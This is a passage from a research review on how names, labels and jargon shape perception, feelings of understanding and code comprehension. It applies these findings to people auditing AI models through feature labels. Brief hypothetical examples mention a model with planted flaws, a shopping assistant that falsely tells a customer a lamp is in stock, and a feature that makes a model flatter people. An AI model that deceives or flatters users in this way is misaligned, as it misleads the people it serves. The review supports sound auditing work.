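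Mertens, Colunga and Kim did find the advantage again in a laboratory experiment with 41 students (*Labels Facilitate Categorical Perception Effects during Novel Category Learning*). Students learned to judge whether an alien was friendly from the tilt of the stripes on its single eye. Accuracy rose faster among students who heard names, although the groups did not differ significantly in any one block of trials. The researchers chose tilt because their earlier work had found an advantage for tilt but not for stripe spacing, so the effect seems to depend a good deal on the task.

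Between rounds of learning, the students did a task that matters more for auditing: they saw pairs of aliens for a fifth of a second and judged whether the two were identical. With names, students noticed 80% of the differences between a friendly alien and a hostile one, but only 76% of equally large differences between two aliens of the same kind. Without names, both figures were about 79%. Names had made differences within a category harder to see than differences between categories, without making the students better at seeing differences overall. The effect was small, and when the team checked the three rounds separately, it was significant only in the second.

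Brojde, Porter and Colunga (2011) found that names can also slow learning down when people have to sort objects by texture and ignore their shape. *Linguistic Overhypotheses in Category Learning* accounts for both results with a computational model in which a name leads the learner to expect a certain kind of category. This expectation speeds up learning when it is right and slows it down when it is wrong.

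### The label-feedback account

Lupyan explains these effects with the label-feedback hypothesis, which Suffill, van Paridon and Lupyan (2024) describe in *Mind Melds*. Under this hypothesis, for example, a child who hears "chair" while looking at many different chairs would link the word mainly to seats and backs, because nearly all chairs have them, while colours and scratches vary. Later, seeing a chair would bring the word to mind, and the word would strengthen the features linked to it. The chair would then seem more typical than it is, and its peculiarities would matter less.

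This predicts that naming hurts memory for individual things. Lupyan's summary of his own research, *Some Past and Present Projects*, reports that people who label a chair "chair" find it harder to remember whether they have seen that particular chair before.

*Language and cognition revisited* offers a rival explanation, that names affect people's decisions rather than their perception. In recordings of brain activity, labels strengthened late signals but left the early, sensory ones unchanged. The researchers also modelled each decision as evidence building up until it reaches a boundary. Labels lowered the boundary, so people answered on less evidence. The researchers attribute this to more efficient processing after the sensory stage, which helps when the label is right. But an auditor with a wrong label might stop reading examples too early. Mismatched labels did slow part of the response,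 so people registered the conflict.

### What people attend to

Infants are useful for testing these ideas because they know few words and eye trackers can record where they look. In *Categorization in infancy*, Althaus and Plunkett (2015) showed 58 one-year-olds eight made-up objects, each a leaf joined to a shell. The leaves were much alike, but the shells varied. Half the infants heard the word "timbo" with each object and half heard nothing. In silence, the researchers then showed both groups an object with a normal leaf but an unusual shell, next to an ordinary one. Infants who had heard the name spent 12.9% of their looking time on the odd object's normal leaf, compared with 4.1% for the others. The infants who had heard the name were still attending to the part the objects shared, even though it was not new.

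Other results from the same experiment suggest that the name, if anything, helped the infants spot an exception rather than making them overlook variation. While learning, both groups looked at the leaf about a third of the time and at the shell the rest. When the odd object appeared, 21 of 29 infants who had heard the name looked at it first, compared with 7 of 27 who had learned in silence.

An earlier study, *Labels Direct Infants' Attention to Commonalities during Novel Category Learning* (Althaus and Mareschal, 2014), found a weaker effect on attention. One-year-olds who heard "Look at the Timbo!" looked more at the part the objects shared than those who heard no speech, but only in the first second of each trial and only for the first four of eight objects. Eight-month-olds showed no effect. "Look at this!" helped one-year-olds learn the category just as well, and early looking did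 not differ significantly between the two phrases, so speech in general may explain part of the result.

Althaus and Mareschal also describe two experiments by other teams in which names had more dramatic effects. In one, ten-month-olds who learned in silence divided a set of items into two groups, but those who heard a single name for all the items formed only one group. In the other, infants who had seen a series of cats in silence then showed more interest in a bear, but infants who had heard names with the cats did not.

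Meaningful names can steer adults' attention too. Fink, Hörster and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-engineering speech and music categorization from a single sound source*, used 30 recordings of the dùndún, a Nigerian drum that can imitate speech. The drummer had intended half of them as speech and half as music. One set of 108 people sorted the recordings into boxes marked "speech-like" and "music-like". Another 180 people sorted them into "Group 1" and "Group 2" and named the groups afterwards. Without the names, the difference between speech and music still influenced the sorting, but other ways of grouping the sounds became more prominent. The researchers recruited the two sets of people separately, so differences between the people may explain some of this change.

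### Agreement between people

Names can also make different people organise the same things more similarly. Suffill and colleagues had 129 students arrange 20 irregular shapes on a screen, with similar shapes close together. The shapes came in two kinds that were easy to tell apart. Beforehand, one group had done a matching exercise while hearing "talp" with one kind and "gek" with the other. A second group had done the same exercise with bursts of white noise, and a third had skipped it. The researchers measured agreement between two people by correlating the distances between all pairs of shapes in their two arrangements.

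| Average agreement | Names | White noise | No exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular shapes (129 students) | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Distorted circles and squares (122 people online) | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

Agreement rose in the first experiment because people who had heard names separated the two kinds more sharply. When the researchers controlled for this sharper separation, the effect of names on agreement disappeared. In the second experiment, sharper separation accounted for most of the effect. The number of groups people made mattered much less, so the names did more than tell people how many groups to form.

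In both experiments the names matched real, visible kinds, so we don't know whether names that grouped the shapes wrongly would have increased agreement as much. *Novel labels increase category coherence* (Suffill, Branigan and Pickering, 2019) found that nonsense names increased agreement only when people were trying to coordinate with each other, which auditors who work separately may not be doing.

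### Names that people try to ignore

Auditors might be able to disregard labels they don't trust. *Intentionality and the Role of Labels in Categorization* (Gervits, Johanson and Papafragou, 2016) tested a similar possibility with 180 students. Each student saw two pictures, for example of two birds, and decided which of them a third picture went with. In the critical trials, the third picture was an even blend of the other two. Marks appeared briefly beside all three pictures and vanished before the students answered, and the third picture's mark matched one of the others. The marks were nonsense names such as "lorp" and "pim", numbers, or symbols made by turning the numbers on their side.

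The researchers told one third of the students that everything on the screen would be helpful, and told another third nothing about the marks. They told the rest to disregard any odd messages, which they said were a glitch from another experiment. The table shows how often students chose the picture with the matching mark. Chance would be 50%.

| Instruction | Names | Numbers | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
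| Pay attention | 86% | 81% | 70% |
| None | 84% | 60% | 59% |
| Disregard | 71% | 55% | 46% |

Students who believed the names were a glitch still followed them 71% of the time, while numbers and symbols had no reliable effect unless the researchers had called them helpful. Each percentage comes from only 20 students making four choices each. An even blend has no right answer, so following the name could not lead to a wrong one. When the third picture clearly resembled one of the others, students almost always chose by appearance, but in those trials the name and the appearance supported the same choice. The experiment therefore did not test whether students would follow a name that clearly conflicted with appearance.

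Removing a name doesn't fully undo its effect. Foroni and Rothbart (2012) had people judge the similarity of drawings of female body types. Drawings with the same label seemed more alike than drawings with different labels. This effect weakened but persisted after the experimenters removed the labels, and it made no difference whether they simply dropped the labels or challenged their validity. Warning auditors that feature labels are often wrong may therefore help only partly, which is one reason to consider hiding the labels at first.

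### Evidence that language is not the cause

If names affect perception by coming to mind, keeping the mind busy with other words should weaken the effect. Kranjec, Lupyan and Chatterjee (2014) tested this in *Categorical Biases in Perceiving Spatial Relations*, and the results did not support Lupyan's account. People saw two crosses side by side, each with a dot, and judged whether the two images were identical. A single word (above, below, left or right) described each of the four regions when the crosses were shaped like ×, but each region needed two words, such as "above" and "left", when they were shaped like +.

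Ten adults took part in the first experiment. When the regions were easy to name, the participants were 3 percentage points better at noticing that the dots were in different regions, but 8.4 points worse at noticing that they were in different places within the same region. Mertens and colleagues found the same pattern with named aliens.

The researchers then had 17 adults do the task while remembering either a colour word or a visual pattern. Overall accuracy was lower with the word (69%) than with the pattern (74%). But the disadvantage within easily named regions was 14.9 points with the word and 14.2 with the pattern, so occupying people's language did not reduce it. In a third experiment, 14 adults practised applying the four words to dot positions for about five minutes, which did not strengthen the effect. These experiments were small enough to have missed a modest influence of language,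 but they suggest that people can miss differences within a nameable category without the name being the cause. The real explanation may be that turning the cross also changes the picture itself.

In *The language network is not engaged in object categorization*, Benn, Ivanova and colleagues (2023) tested whether categorizing objects depends on the brain's language regions. Lupyan and colleagues had proposed that names help most with categories whose members have only one feature in common, such as yellow things, because the word "yellow" keeps attention on colour. If so, people who have trouble with language should find such categories especially hard compared with categories like animals. Benn and colleagues found no such pattern in 11 people with aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage. In a second study, three of five people with severe difficulty finding words did show it.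 Brain scans of healthy adults showed little activity in language regions for either type of category. The active regions belonged to a network that supports many kinds of demanding mental tasks.

These null results weaken label feedback as an explanation more than they weaken the case that labels influence auditors. The experiments tested whether people silently use language to sort things or judge positions that they already know how to describe. An auditor reads a label on a screen while trying to understand an unfamiliar pattern, and a wrong label can mislead by supplying false information, whichever brain regions are involved. Kaicher's failed replication is the more serious problem because it casts doubt on whether names help people learn.

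### A prediction for auditors

None of these experiments involved model features or hidden flaws, and they measured learning, looking and sorting rather than confidence, so applying them to auditors is an inference. If the effects carry over, a label should help an auditor recognise the pattern that a feature's examples share, but make exceptions among them easier to miss.

Suppose a feature is labeled "product endorsements" and its 20 top-activating examples are all advertisements, six of which recommend the same brand of headphones. The repeated brand is the clue to a planted flaw, but the auditor may miss it because every example fits the label. A cake recipe among the advertisements would probably stand out, as the unusual shell did for the infants. Auditors would therefore be most likely to miss exceptions that fit the label. A label could also hide a second pattern, just as infants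 merged two groups of items when both had the same name. These effects may be larger with real labels than with nonsense words, because auditors learn from a real label what to look for.

If a shared label makes auditors see the examples in the same way, their agreement is weak evidence that the label is right. If 70% of labels are right and two auditors independently judge whether a label fits, each with 80% accuracy, approval from both raises the probability that it is right from 70% to 97%. But if reading the label leads both of them to approve it regardless, the probability stays at 70%. Real auditors presumably fall somewhere in between. Two auditors who wrote similar descriptions before seeing the label would provide much better evidence.

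## Experiments on how names create a feeling of understanding

Auditors want to know what patterns a model's features share and why the model behaves as it does. A name can seem to explain the behavior even when it adds no information. Molière made fun of this in *Le Malade imaginaire* (1673), where a student doctor explains that opium makes people sleep because it contains a "dormitive virtue", meaning a power to cause sleep, and the examiners applaud. Psychologists have since tested whether ordinary people accept such explanations, usually by asking how satisfying they find them. The answers are a rough measure of how well people feel they understand.

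### An invented disorder

*The explanatory effect of a label* (Giffin, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo, 2017) reports an experiment with a made-up disorder called "Depathapy". The 160 participants, American adults recruited online, each read one short story about someone behaving oddly. In one story, Randy takes an expensive painting from his office after a colleague jokes that he should. Half the readers learned that Randy had Depathapy, a tendency to copy other people and follow their orders. The other half read the same sentence without the name. The other stories described different behaviour, such as hitting a boss, but used the same name, so the word carried no information of its own.

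Readers then rated how satisfying the explanation was, from 1 to 7. The average was 4.4 with the name and 3.4 without it. The one-point difference is sizeable, but 4.4 is only slightly above the middle of the scale.

The researchers ran the experiment twice more, each time with 160 new people and slightly different wording.

| What the explanation attributed to Randy | With name | Without name |
|---|---|---|
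| A tendency | 4.40 | 3.40 |
| A condition "defined by" the tendency | 4.39 | 3.58 |
| A condition that "causes" the tendency | 4.08 | about 4.3 |

(The paper prints the last figure as 3.74, but this is almost certainly a misprint, because the significance tests it reports only work out if the average was about 4.3.)

The name still made explanations more satisfying when they called the tendency a condition, but not when they said that the condition *caused* the tendency. Giffin and colleagues conclude that people take a name as a sign of a hidden cause, so a name adds nothing once the explanation explicitly mentions a cause. In the first two experiments, people who read the name were also more inclined to believe that the tendency had the same cause in everyone who had it, and this belief accounted for part of the difference in satisfaction.

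Aslanov, Sudorgina and Kotov (2022), in *The Explanatory Effect of a Label*, repeated the first experiment in Russian with 314 people, most of them students. The name again made the explanation more satisfying, but the effect was smaller, accounting for about 3% of the variation in ratings compared with 7% in the original. This time the name did not make people more likely to believe in a common cause, which does not fit well with the hidden-cause account.

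They then had 133 other students read a story and answer the questions from memory a week later. Students who had read the name still blamed the character less and were still more likely to expect the same behaviour from other people with the tendency. The effect on satisfaction was not significant in this experiment, and the pooled data from both experiments gave weaker evidence for it (p = 0.054) than the first experiment alone (p = 0.001). The effect on satisfaction after a week was therefore probably small, if it existed at all.

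Only 5 of the 68 students who had read the word "depathapy" mentioned it when they retold the story. But 72% of the 68 described the behaviour as an illness, compared with 25% of the students who had read no name. Aslanov and colleagues argue that the name led people to classify the behaviour as a disease and then apply what they knew about diseases. The name also helped students remember the story's facts (they recalled 37%, compared with 27% for those who had read no name). If feature labels work in the same way, an auditor could forget a feature's label and still think of the feature as the kind of thing the label named.

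### Names that other people use

Hemmatian and Sloman propose instead that a name is satisfying because it points to knowledge that other people have. They call a name entrenched when a community commonly uses it. In one of their tests, described in *Cognitive Neuroscience Meets the Community of Knowledge*, people learned that "Carimaeric" was the word for stars whose size and brightness vary over time. Someone then asked why a particular star's size and brightness varied, and the answer was that the star was Carimaeric. People thought this answered the question better if the word was entrenched, although the answer was equally uninformative either way.

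Hemmatian, Chan and Sloman (2020), in *What Gives a Diagnostic Label Value?*, tested how people rate diagnostic names as explanations. In one story, a psychiatrist asks two colleagues why a patient has unfounded worries about parasites, and one replies, "Because he has perreptophobia." Some readers were told that mental health experts accepted this name. Others were told that the colleagues had found no record of the condition and made the name up themselves. Both groups read that nothing else was known about the condition. Readers rated the name higher as an explanation when they were told that experts accepted it.

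It also did so in a second experiment, with 360 people, in which some stories stated that the symptoms occurred together by accident and had no shared cause. In those stories, common use of the name made readers more inclined to believe in a shared cause, even though the story had just ruled one out.

The team also tested mental health professionals, apparently about 130 of them. The professionals generally gave empty explanations low ratings, but they still preferred accepted names to new ones. The evidence for this preference is weak (p = 0.039), and the preference disappeared when the order of the questions drew attention to what the researchers were varying. Laypeople kept the preference even then. In an older study that Giffin and colleagues describe, adding irrelevant neuroscience to a circular explanation made it more satisfying to novices but not to experts. Specialist auditors might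 therefore be less impressed by a feature label than the public, particularly if something reminds them to be suspicious of it.

Each account fits some of the evidence poorly. People who read about Depathapy did not think it more likely that experts recognised the disorder or that a doctor had diagnosed it, so the name probably didn't work by pointing to expert knowledge. The parasite story used the same name for both groups, so the presence of a name can't explain why it mattered whether the name was in common use. But the accounts are compatible if people infer a cause from a name and infer it more readily when others use the name, as they did in the second diagnosis experiment.

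Other people's knowledge can create a feeling of understanding even without a name. *You Understand, So I Understand* describes experiments in which people read about made-up discoveries, such as glowing rocks. When they learned that someone else understood how a phenomenon worked, they believed they understood it too, although nobody had explained it to them.

Who uses the name also matters. Molnar and Sloman (2025), in *Label Entrenchment Heuristic in Political Communities*, found that American partisans rated a circular explanation as more informative if either party commonly used its label than if neither did. The partisans found the explanation more persuasive if the party was their own. Interpretability researchers might likewise give too much credit to terms their colleagues use, though nobody seems to have tested this.

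### Definitions don't remove the effect

In *Tautological formal explanations are satisfactory regardless of prior knowledge*, Aslanov and Guerra (2024) tested whether an empty explanation loses its appeal once people know exactly what the name means. They gave Chilean students three kinds of answer to questions such as why an atom has an electric charge. One repeated the question openly, "because it is an electrically charged atom". Another used a name, "because it is an ion". The third gave a real reason, that the atom had different numbers of electrons and protons.

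In their second experiment, the definition of the name appeared on the same screen, so students could see that "ion" only meant a charged atom. On a scale from 1 to 7, they still rated the name about one point higher than the open repetition, and the real reason about 0.8 points higher than the name. The analysis included only 28 students, but the researchers had found the same order in larger samples from Chile and Russia, reported in *Tautological formal explanations* (2023).

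The comparison is a little unfair because the open repetition sounds like a joke or an insult, while "ion" sounds like an attempt to answer and may remind people of other things they know about ions. Still, the result suggests that knowing how labels are made won't necessarily protect auditors from empty explanations.

### Technical terms and gaps in explanations

Cruz and Lombrozo (2025) ran the largest set of experiments, reported in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*. In nine studies with 6,698 people, they investigated why technical terms make some explanations more satisfying even though they make explanations harder to understand.

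The first three studies used explanations that were circular, partial or complete. One question was why scented candles cause bladder cancer. The circular answer was that burning them changes how bladder cells replicate, which leads to cancer. The complete answer was that dangerous chemicals enter the body, attach to genetic material and damage it, so that cells multiply out of control. The researchers then either added technical terms, such as "base excision repair", or replaced some of the plain words with them. The table shows how ratings on scales from 1 to 7 changed compared with the plain version.

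| Explanation | Satisfaction: terms added | Satisfaction: terms replacing plain words | Comprehensibility: terms added | Comprehensibility: terms replacing plain words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | +0.68 | +0.40 | −0.10 (not significant) | −0.48 |
| Partial | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Complete | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.39 | −0.55 | −0.83 |

Technical terms therefore made only the circular explanations more satisfying. They never made an explanation easier to understand and usually made it harder.

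Cruz and Lombrozo think that people notice the gap in a plain circular explanation, but assume that an unfamiliar term fills it. Someone who reads that candles change "base excision repair" would assume that this links candles to cancer. In a fourth study, with 1,014 people, the researchers asked how large the gaps in each explanation were. Adding technical terms to circular explanations made people see fewer gaps, which accounted for part of the increase in satisfaction.

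Technical terms made only the circular explanations more satisfying. Perceived expertise doesn't explain this difference, because the terms made the writer seem like an expert in both circular and complete explanations.

To rule out the possibility that some readers knew the terms and learned something from them, the researchers scrambled the letters, so that "hydrolysis and acidogenesis" became "dryholysis and egenacidosis". The invented terms also made circular explanations more satisfying, and readers saw fewer gaps in them. The same happened in a further study with 1,012 people, where the explanations appeared in fake social media posts and each person rated only one post. This time, perceived gaps statistically accounted for the whole effect on satisfaction. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, since people gave both ratings at the same time and may have reported fewer gaps in an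 explanation because they liked it.

### Two ways to weaken the effect

Better evidence comes from two studies in which Cruz and Lombrozo made people confront the gaps in explanations. In the first, 1,026 people rated an explanation, spent at least 30 seconds answering a question about it, and then rated it again. For the candles, the question was how exposure to dangerous chemicals changes the way cells replicate. Only the complete explanation contained the answer. Technical terms raised satisfaction with circular explanations by about 0.95 points before the question and about 0.55 points after it.

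In the second study, 512 people read circular explanations and then wrote their own for the same phenomena. The advantage of technical terms fell from about 1.1 points to about 0.5. Explanations with technical terms became less satisfying while plain ones became slightly more satisfying, so people had not simply become harsher judges of all explanations.

Both exercises cut the effect roughly in half. They work by making people use an explanation, whereas participants in Aslanov and Guerra's experiment only had to read the definitions. The studies differed in other ways too, but an auditor who has to predict something from a label will probably notice more of what the label leaves out than one who has only seen a warning.

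The second study also measured felt understanding more directly, by asking people how highly others would rate their explanation. Before writing, people expected to do about 0.8 points better if they had read technical terms, but after writing the difference fell to about 0.2. In a subsample of 374 people whose explanations were good enough to analyse, only 22% of the explanations written after reading technical terms contained any.

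Another 421 people rated these explanations. Those without technical terms were not rated significantly higher than explanations by people who had read only plain text, although their writers had expected them to be better. Those that repeated technical terms from the circular explanations were rated about 0.9 points higher, so the terms impressed these readers too.

### When a name is good evidence of a cause

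Inferring a cause from a name is often sensible, because people don't name every pattern they see, and the ones they name are more likely to be stable or important. Giffin and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which children heard either that a girl was "a carrot eater" or that she "eats carrots whenever she can". Those who heard the noun were more likely to think she would still eat carrots later. An adult might well draw the same conclusion, because people tend to use such nouns for lasting habits.

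Suppose half of all odd patterns of behaviour have a single cause, and doctors name 60% of those that do and 20% of those that don't. Learning that a pattern has a name then raises the probability that it has a single cause from 50% to 75%. If doctors named every pattern, the probability would stay at 50%, because a name is informative only when people are selective about what they name.

Relying on other people's knowledge can be just as reasonable. Few patients can explain what an antibiotic does to a bacterium, but they can use a technical term to look up the explanation or ask a doctor. Cruz and Lombrozo suggest that a term can serve as a placeholder for understanding that other people have. On this view, it is not irrational for a reader to find an explanation that uses such a term satisfying, as long as someone has the missing knowledge. Hemmatian and colleagues think that widely used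 names usually carry information, so people trust them out of habit even when they carry none.

### A feature labelled "deception"

These experiments didn't use feature labels, so applying their results to auditors is an inference. Suppose a shopping assistant tells a customer that a sold-out lamp is in stock, and an auditor sees that a feature labelled "deception" was active. The explanation "The model gave a false answer because its deception feature was active" has much the same form as the explanation of why Randy took the painting.

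If the label comes from texts about lying, the explanation shows only that a feature usually active on such texts was also active here. It doesn't show whether the model had information that the lamp had sold out, or whether the feature affected the answer. The stock list may have been out of date, and the feature may have been active because the customer had complained that another shop had lied to them. An auditor who is satisfied with the label may never check the list.

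The usual reasons for trusting a name are weak for feature labels. Labelling pipelines name nearly every feature, so having a name is no evidence that a feature corresponds to anything important in the model. There may also be nobody who has studied the particular feature labelled "deception". The label can still seem credible because the word is well established and people know a great deal about lying.

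Feature labels also differ from Depathapy in ways that should make them less misleading. "Deception" has a meaning, and an accurate label gives the auditor information about when the feature is active. The auditor can also test the label, for example by suppressing the feature and checking whether the false answer disappears. If it does, the auditor has something closer to a complete explanation, and Cruz and Lombrozo's results suggest that the name would then add little or no satisfaction. Labels should be most misleading when the auditor has little other information.

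"Deception" is an everyday word, so it may not impress people the way "egenacidosis" does. But Cruz and Lombrozo suspect that other signs of expertise, such as inscrutable graphics and formulas, may have similar effects to technical terms. A feature page that shows a label beside activation values and coloured tokens has many such signs.

### Satisfaction is not confidence

None of these experiments shows that names make people overconfident, because a rating of 5 out of 7 for an explanation can't turn out to be right or wrong. An auditor might find a label very satisfying and still think there is only a 60% chance that the model is flawed.

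Cruz and Lombrozo found that technical terms in circular explanations made people more satisfied but less confident that they could decide whether the claim in question was correct, for example that scented candles cause bladder cancer. *The effect of jargon on perceptions of explanation quality* (Cruz and Lombrozo, 2024), an earlier report of their first three studies, states that technical terms lowered this confidence whether or not the explanation was complete. The terms also made people more inclined to ask an expert before deciding. If auditors reacted the same way, labels might make them feel that an explanation exists while leaving them more cautious about their own verdicts.

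That would be reassuring, but a plain word like "deception" may not have the same effect, because it doesn't remind auditors of what they don't know. The question was also about how well people could judge a scientific claim from their own knowledge, whereas an auditor uses the label as evidence for a verdict.

The closest thing to a test of overconfidence is a comparison of how good people expected their explanations to seem with how others rated them. People underestimated their explanations whether or not they had read technical terms, although Cruz and Lombrozo had predicted that reading the terms would make people overestimate them. The terms did make some people worse at telling their better explanations from their worse ones. Among those who read technical terms but did not use them, expectations before writing had almost no correlation with the ratings (0.06). The correlation rose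 after writing but was still very low (0.16).

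## Experiments with names and comments in program code

Experiments with program code can show whether names lead people to false conclusions, which satisfaction ratings could not. A programmer reading an unfamiliar function is in much the same position as an auditor reading a feature, because both see ordinary words that may not accurately describe the formal object they are attached to. But researchers can establish exactly what a function does, so they can mark the programmer's answer right or wrong.

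Names in code are as optional as feature labels, because a program runs the same way whether a variable is called `price` or `x`. Each name is one person's choice among many. In *Reproducing, Extending, and Analyzing Naming Experiments*, Alpern, Lazer and colleagues (2024) gave developers code with single-letter variable names and asked them to suggest better names. As in earlier work, two developers seldom chose the same name for the same variable, partly because they disagreed about which ideas a name should include.

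### Real names that were worse than letters

Avidan and Feitelson (2017), in *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*, asked nine professional developers to explain what short Java functions did. The six functions came from widely used software libraries and were shown with their names hidden. Some developers saw the original variable names from the start. Others first saw only a, b, c and so on. After they answered, or after ten minutes, the experimenter revealed some of the real names, and later the rest. The table shows how long people took to reach a correct explanation, unless otherwise noted.

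| Function | Original names from the start | Letters first |
|---|---|---|
| `reverse` | 2.5–8 minutes | 7–19 minutes |
| `indexOfAny` | 2–7 minutes | 12.5–22 minutes |
| `substringsBetween` | 6–15 minutes | 15–18 minutes |
| `repeat` | 3.5–6.5 minutes | 5–11 minutes (difference not significant) |
| `replaceChars` | 4.5–10 minutes, but 2 of 4 people were wrong | 8–12 minutes, all correct |
| `abbreviateMiddle` | one person wrong, one gave up after 21 minutes | about as long, all correct |

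Names saved a lot of time in the first three functions. They could also help developers notice real details of the code. The function `reverse` reverses part of a list and leaves out the end position, but none of the six developers who first saw the code with letters in place of names noticed this until they saw the name `endIndexExclusive`.

The names in `replaceChars` had the opposite effect. This function replaces single characters, so searching for "ho" and replacing it with "jy" turns "hello" into "jelly". Its variables are named `searchChars` and `replaceChars`, and three of the four developers who saw these names at the start thought it was clear that the function replaced one piece of text with another, which would leave "hello" unchanged because it doesn't contain "ho". One of the three changed his mind after reading further, but the other two never did.

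Avidan and Feitelson realised how bad some of the names were only after the experiment had begun; they had not been looking for bad names. Feitelson (2021), in *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension*, later pointed out that everyone who made a mistake had been given the original names, and warned researchers that names that look fine to them may mislead their participants.

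The developers who started with letters eventually saw real names, and for `replaceChars` they needed only the first set to reach the right answer. They may have avoided the mistake because they had studied the code before they read the names. If so, an auditor might benefit from looking at a feature's examples before seeing its label. But with only four or five people per version, the evidence for this is weak.

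Avidan and Feitelson also noticed that developers working on `indexOfAny` became more confident as they saw more names, even when their answers stayed the same. These names were accurate, so the developers may have been right to feel more confident, though they could also have been overconfident.

In a larger experiment, changing the names made much less difference. In *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026), 50 computer science students predicted the output of short functions. They were right 40.5% of the time with the original variable names, 38.7% with meaningless names, and 38.0% with names borrowed from unrelated functions. Scrambling the order in which the code ran lowered accuracy more, to 34.2%. In Python, students were at least as accurate with some of the renamed versions as with the originals.

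Each version received only about 120 answers, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of ten points. The borrowed names were also mostly irrelevant, such as `smoothArea` for a function that calculates a number sequence, and readers can probably dismiss such names more easily than ones that are nearly right. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) tested language models on code with confusing names and placeholders and found that they are sensitive to names too. Bad labels may therefore also mislead AI agents that audit models.

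### Machine-written names in decompiled code

Most software reaches its users as machine code, which a compiler produces from the text that programmers write. A processor doesn't need variable names or comments, so the compiler discards them. To understand a virus, for example, security analysts use a decompiler to turn its machine code back into something readable. The decompiled code does the same thing as the original, but its variables have names like `a1` and `v5`. Some newer tools use AI to guess more meaningful names from the surrounding code, much as language models guess labels for features from examples.

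Yang, Grandel and colleagues (2025), in *A Human Study of Automatically Generated Decompiler Annotations*, tested one of these tools, DIRTY. Their 40 participants (30 students, nine professionals and one unemployed person) all had some experience of reverse engineering (working out how software works without its source code). Everyone saw the same four functions. For each one, participants were randomly given either the plain decompiled code or a version with DIRTY's guesses at the variables' names and types (the kind of data each variable holds). They answered two questions about each function, such as what value a variable would have at a certain line.

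DIRTY's guesses did not make people significantly more accurate or faster. The estimated effect on accuracy was slightly negative, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 40% lower odds of a correct answer to 45% higher odds.

DIRTY's suggestions did have a clear effect on one question, about the function `postorder`. This function goes through a tree of data and runs another function on each item. Participants had to say which of its three inputs was the tree, which was the other function, and which was extra information. DIRTY suggested sensible names but swapped two of them, so the extra information got the name `cmp` (short for "compare") and a type that marked it as a function. Almost everyone with the plain code answered correctly, but nearly half of those with DIRTY's names got it wrong.

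They could have caught the error, because a later line of the code used an input other than `cmp` as a function. People who answered correctly generally said they had looked at how the code used each input. One who answered incorrectly wrote, "The main giveaway is the naming."

People's opinions of DIRTY poorly reflected how much it had helped them. They clearly preferred its variable names to the decompiler's, but their ratings of the names had no detectable relationship with accuracy. Those who answered incorrectly trusted its types more than those who answered correctly. On another function, DIRTY seemed to make people faster and more accurate, yet many complained that its types had hindered them. The study did not measure overconfidence, because Yang and colleagues asked people whether the names and types helped, not how sure they were of their answers.

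### Why another tool's names seemed to help

In *Len or index or count, anything but v1*, Pal, Bajaj and colleagues (2024) got a more encouraging result with their own tool, VarBERT. Twenty-seven students looked at 13 decompiled functions, some with VarBERT's names and some without, and chose the best of four descriptions of each function. With the names, they were right 66.7% of the time and took 110 seconds per function, compared with 55.5% and 124 seconds without them. All but one student said that meaningful names made the functions easier to understand.

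Part of the explanation is probably that VarBERT's names in this study were unusually good. Pal and colleagues used only functions for which VarBERT had guessed at least 75% of the names correctly. Its average on similar code was about 40% to 60%, depending on the test. Yang and colleagues had no such rule, and their four functions included names that were wrong or attached to the wrong variable.

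The questions also differed. Choosing a description requires only a general idea of what a function does, which a few accurate names may be enough to provide, whereas saying which input plays which role requires reading the code. If the same is true of feature labels, they should be more useful for finding a feature related to flattery than for deciding whether that feature makes a model flatter people.

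The results may not conflict, since both studies were small and a modest benefit would be compatible with either. Still, the average benefit must depend on how often the names are right. As a rough illustration, if good names raised accuracy by 11 points, as in the VarBERT study, and bad names lowered it by 40, roughly as happened with `postorder`, names would have to be good about 78% of the time to help on average. Most bad names are presumably less damaging than that, so the real threshold is probably lower.

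### Comments that leave something out

Feature labels are often phrases or sentences, so they are more like comments than variable names. Comments are plain-language notes that explain code to readers. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) varied the quality of comments and measured both accuracy and confidence, so it is the closest of these experiments to a test of feature labels.

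The experiment had 86 participants, all Python programmers and two thirds of them professionals. Each participant saw up to ten functions, along with an assertion that a language model had written about each function's output. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a given condition is false. Participants judged whether each assertion was correct, meaning that it would never raise an error when the function worked properly, and rated their confidence from 0 to 5. About half of the assertions were incorrect.

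The researchers used 26 functions, each with one correct and one incorrect assertion. They prepared five versions of every assertion, four with different kinds of comment and one without a comment. The comments described the assertion, not the function, so an accurate comment could accompany an incorrect assertion. The table gives examples for an assertion about a function that finds the elements two lists have in common. The assertion requires the result to be sorted, to have no duplicates, and to contain only elements that are in both lists.

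| Comment | Example | Average time to answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 94 seconds |
| Exact | states all of these requirements | 115 seconds |
| Over-specified | adds that each element must occur exactly once in both lists | 110 seconds |
| Under-specified | doesn't mention duplicates | 112 seconds |
| Incorrect | says only that the result must include every shared element | 105 seconds |

Participants recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones. If we treat incorrect assertions as the flaws to detect, the hit rate was 49.0% and the false-alarm rate was 26.1%, which gives a d-prime of about 0.6. Participants could tell correct assertions from incorrect ones, though not very well. They were also too ready to accept assertions, rejecting only about 38% when half were wrong.

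Participants' confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether or not the assertion was correct, and whether or not they had judged it correctly, so it was almost useless for deciding which judgments to trust. Participants did not rate their confidence as a probability, so their overconfidence can't be calculated in percentage points. Programming experience didn't predict accuracy either.

Even exact comments brought no significant improvement over having none, although Kaufman and colleagues had predicted that comments would help. People spent about 20 seconds longer on each judgment when they had a comment. Under-specified comments seem to have done harm. People who read them had 42% lower odds of a correct judgment than people who read exact comments. They were right 54.3% of the time, compared with 62.7% for people without comments, although the researchers did not report a significance test for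 that comparison. Under-specified comments also raised average confidence from 3.99 to 4.25.

The evidence for this pattern, which critics of feature labels worry about, is not strong. The difference in accuracy between under-specified and exact comments was only just significant (p = 0.037), and the researchers compared several kinds of comment without correcting for multiple comparisons. The rise in confidence is better supported (p = 0.005) but was only a quarter of a point. The comments also came from GPT-3.5, an old model, though the researchers checked and sorted them by hand.

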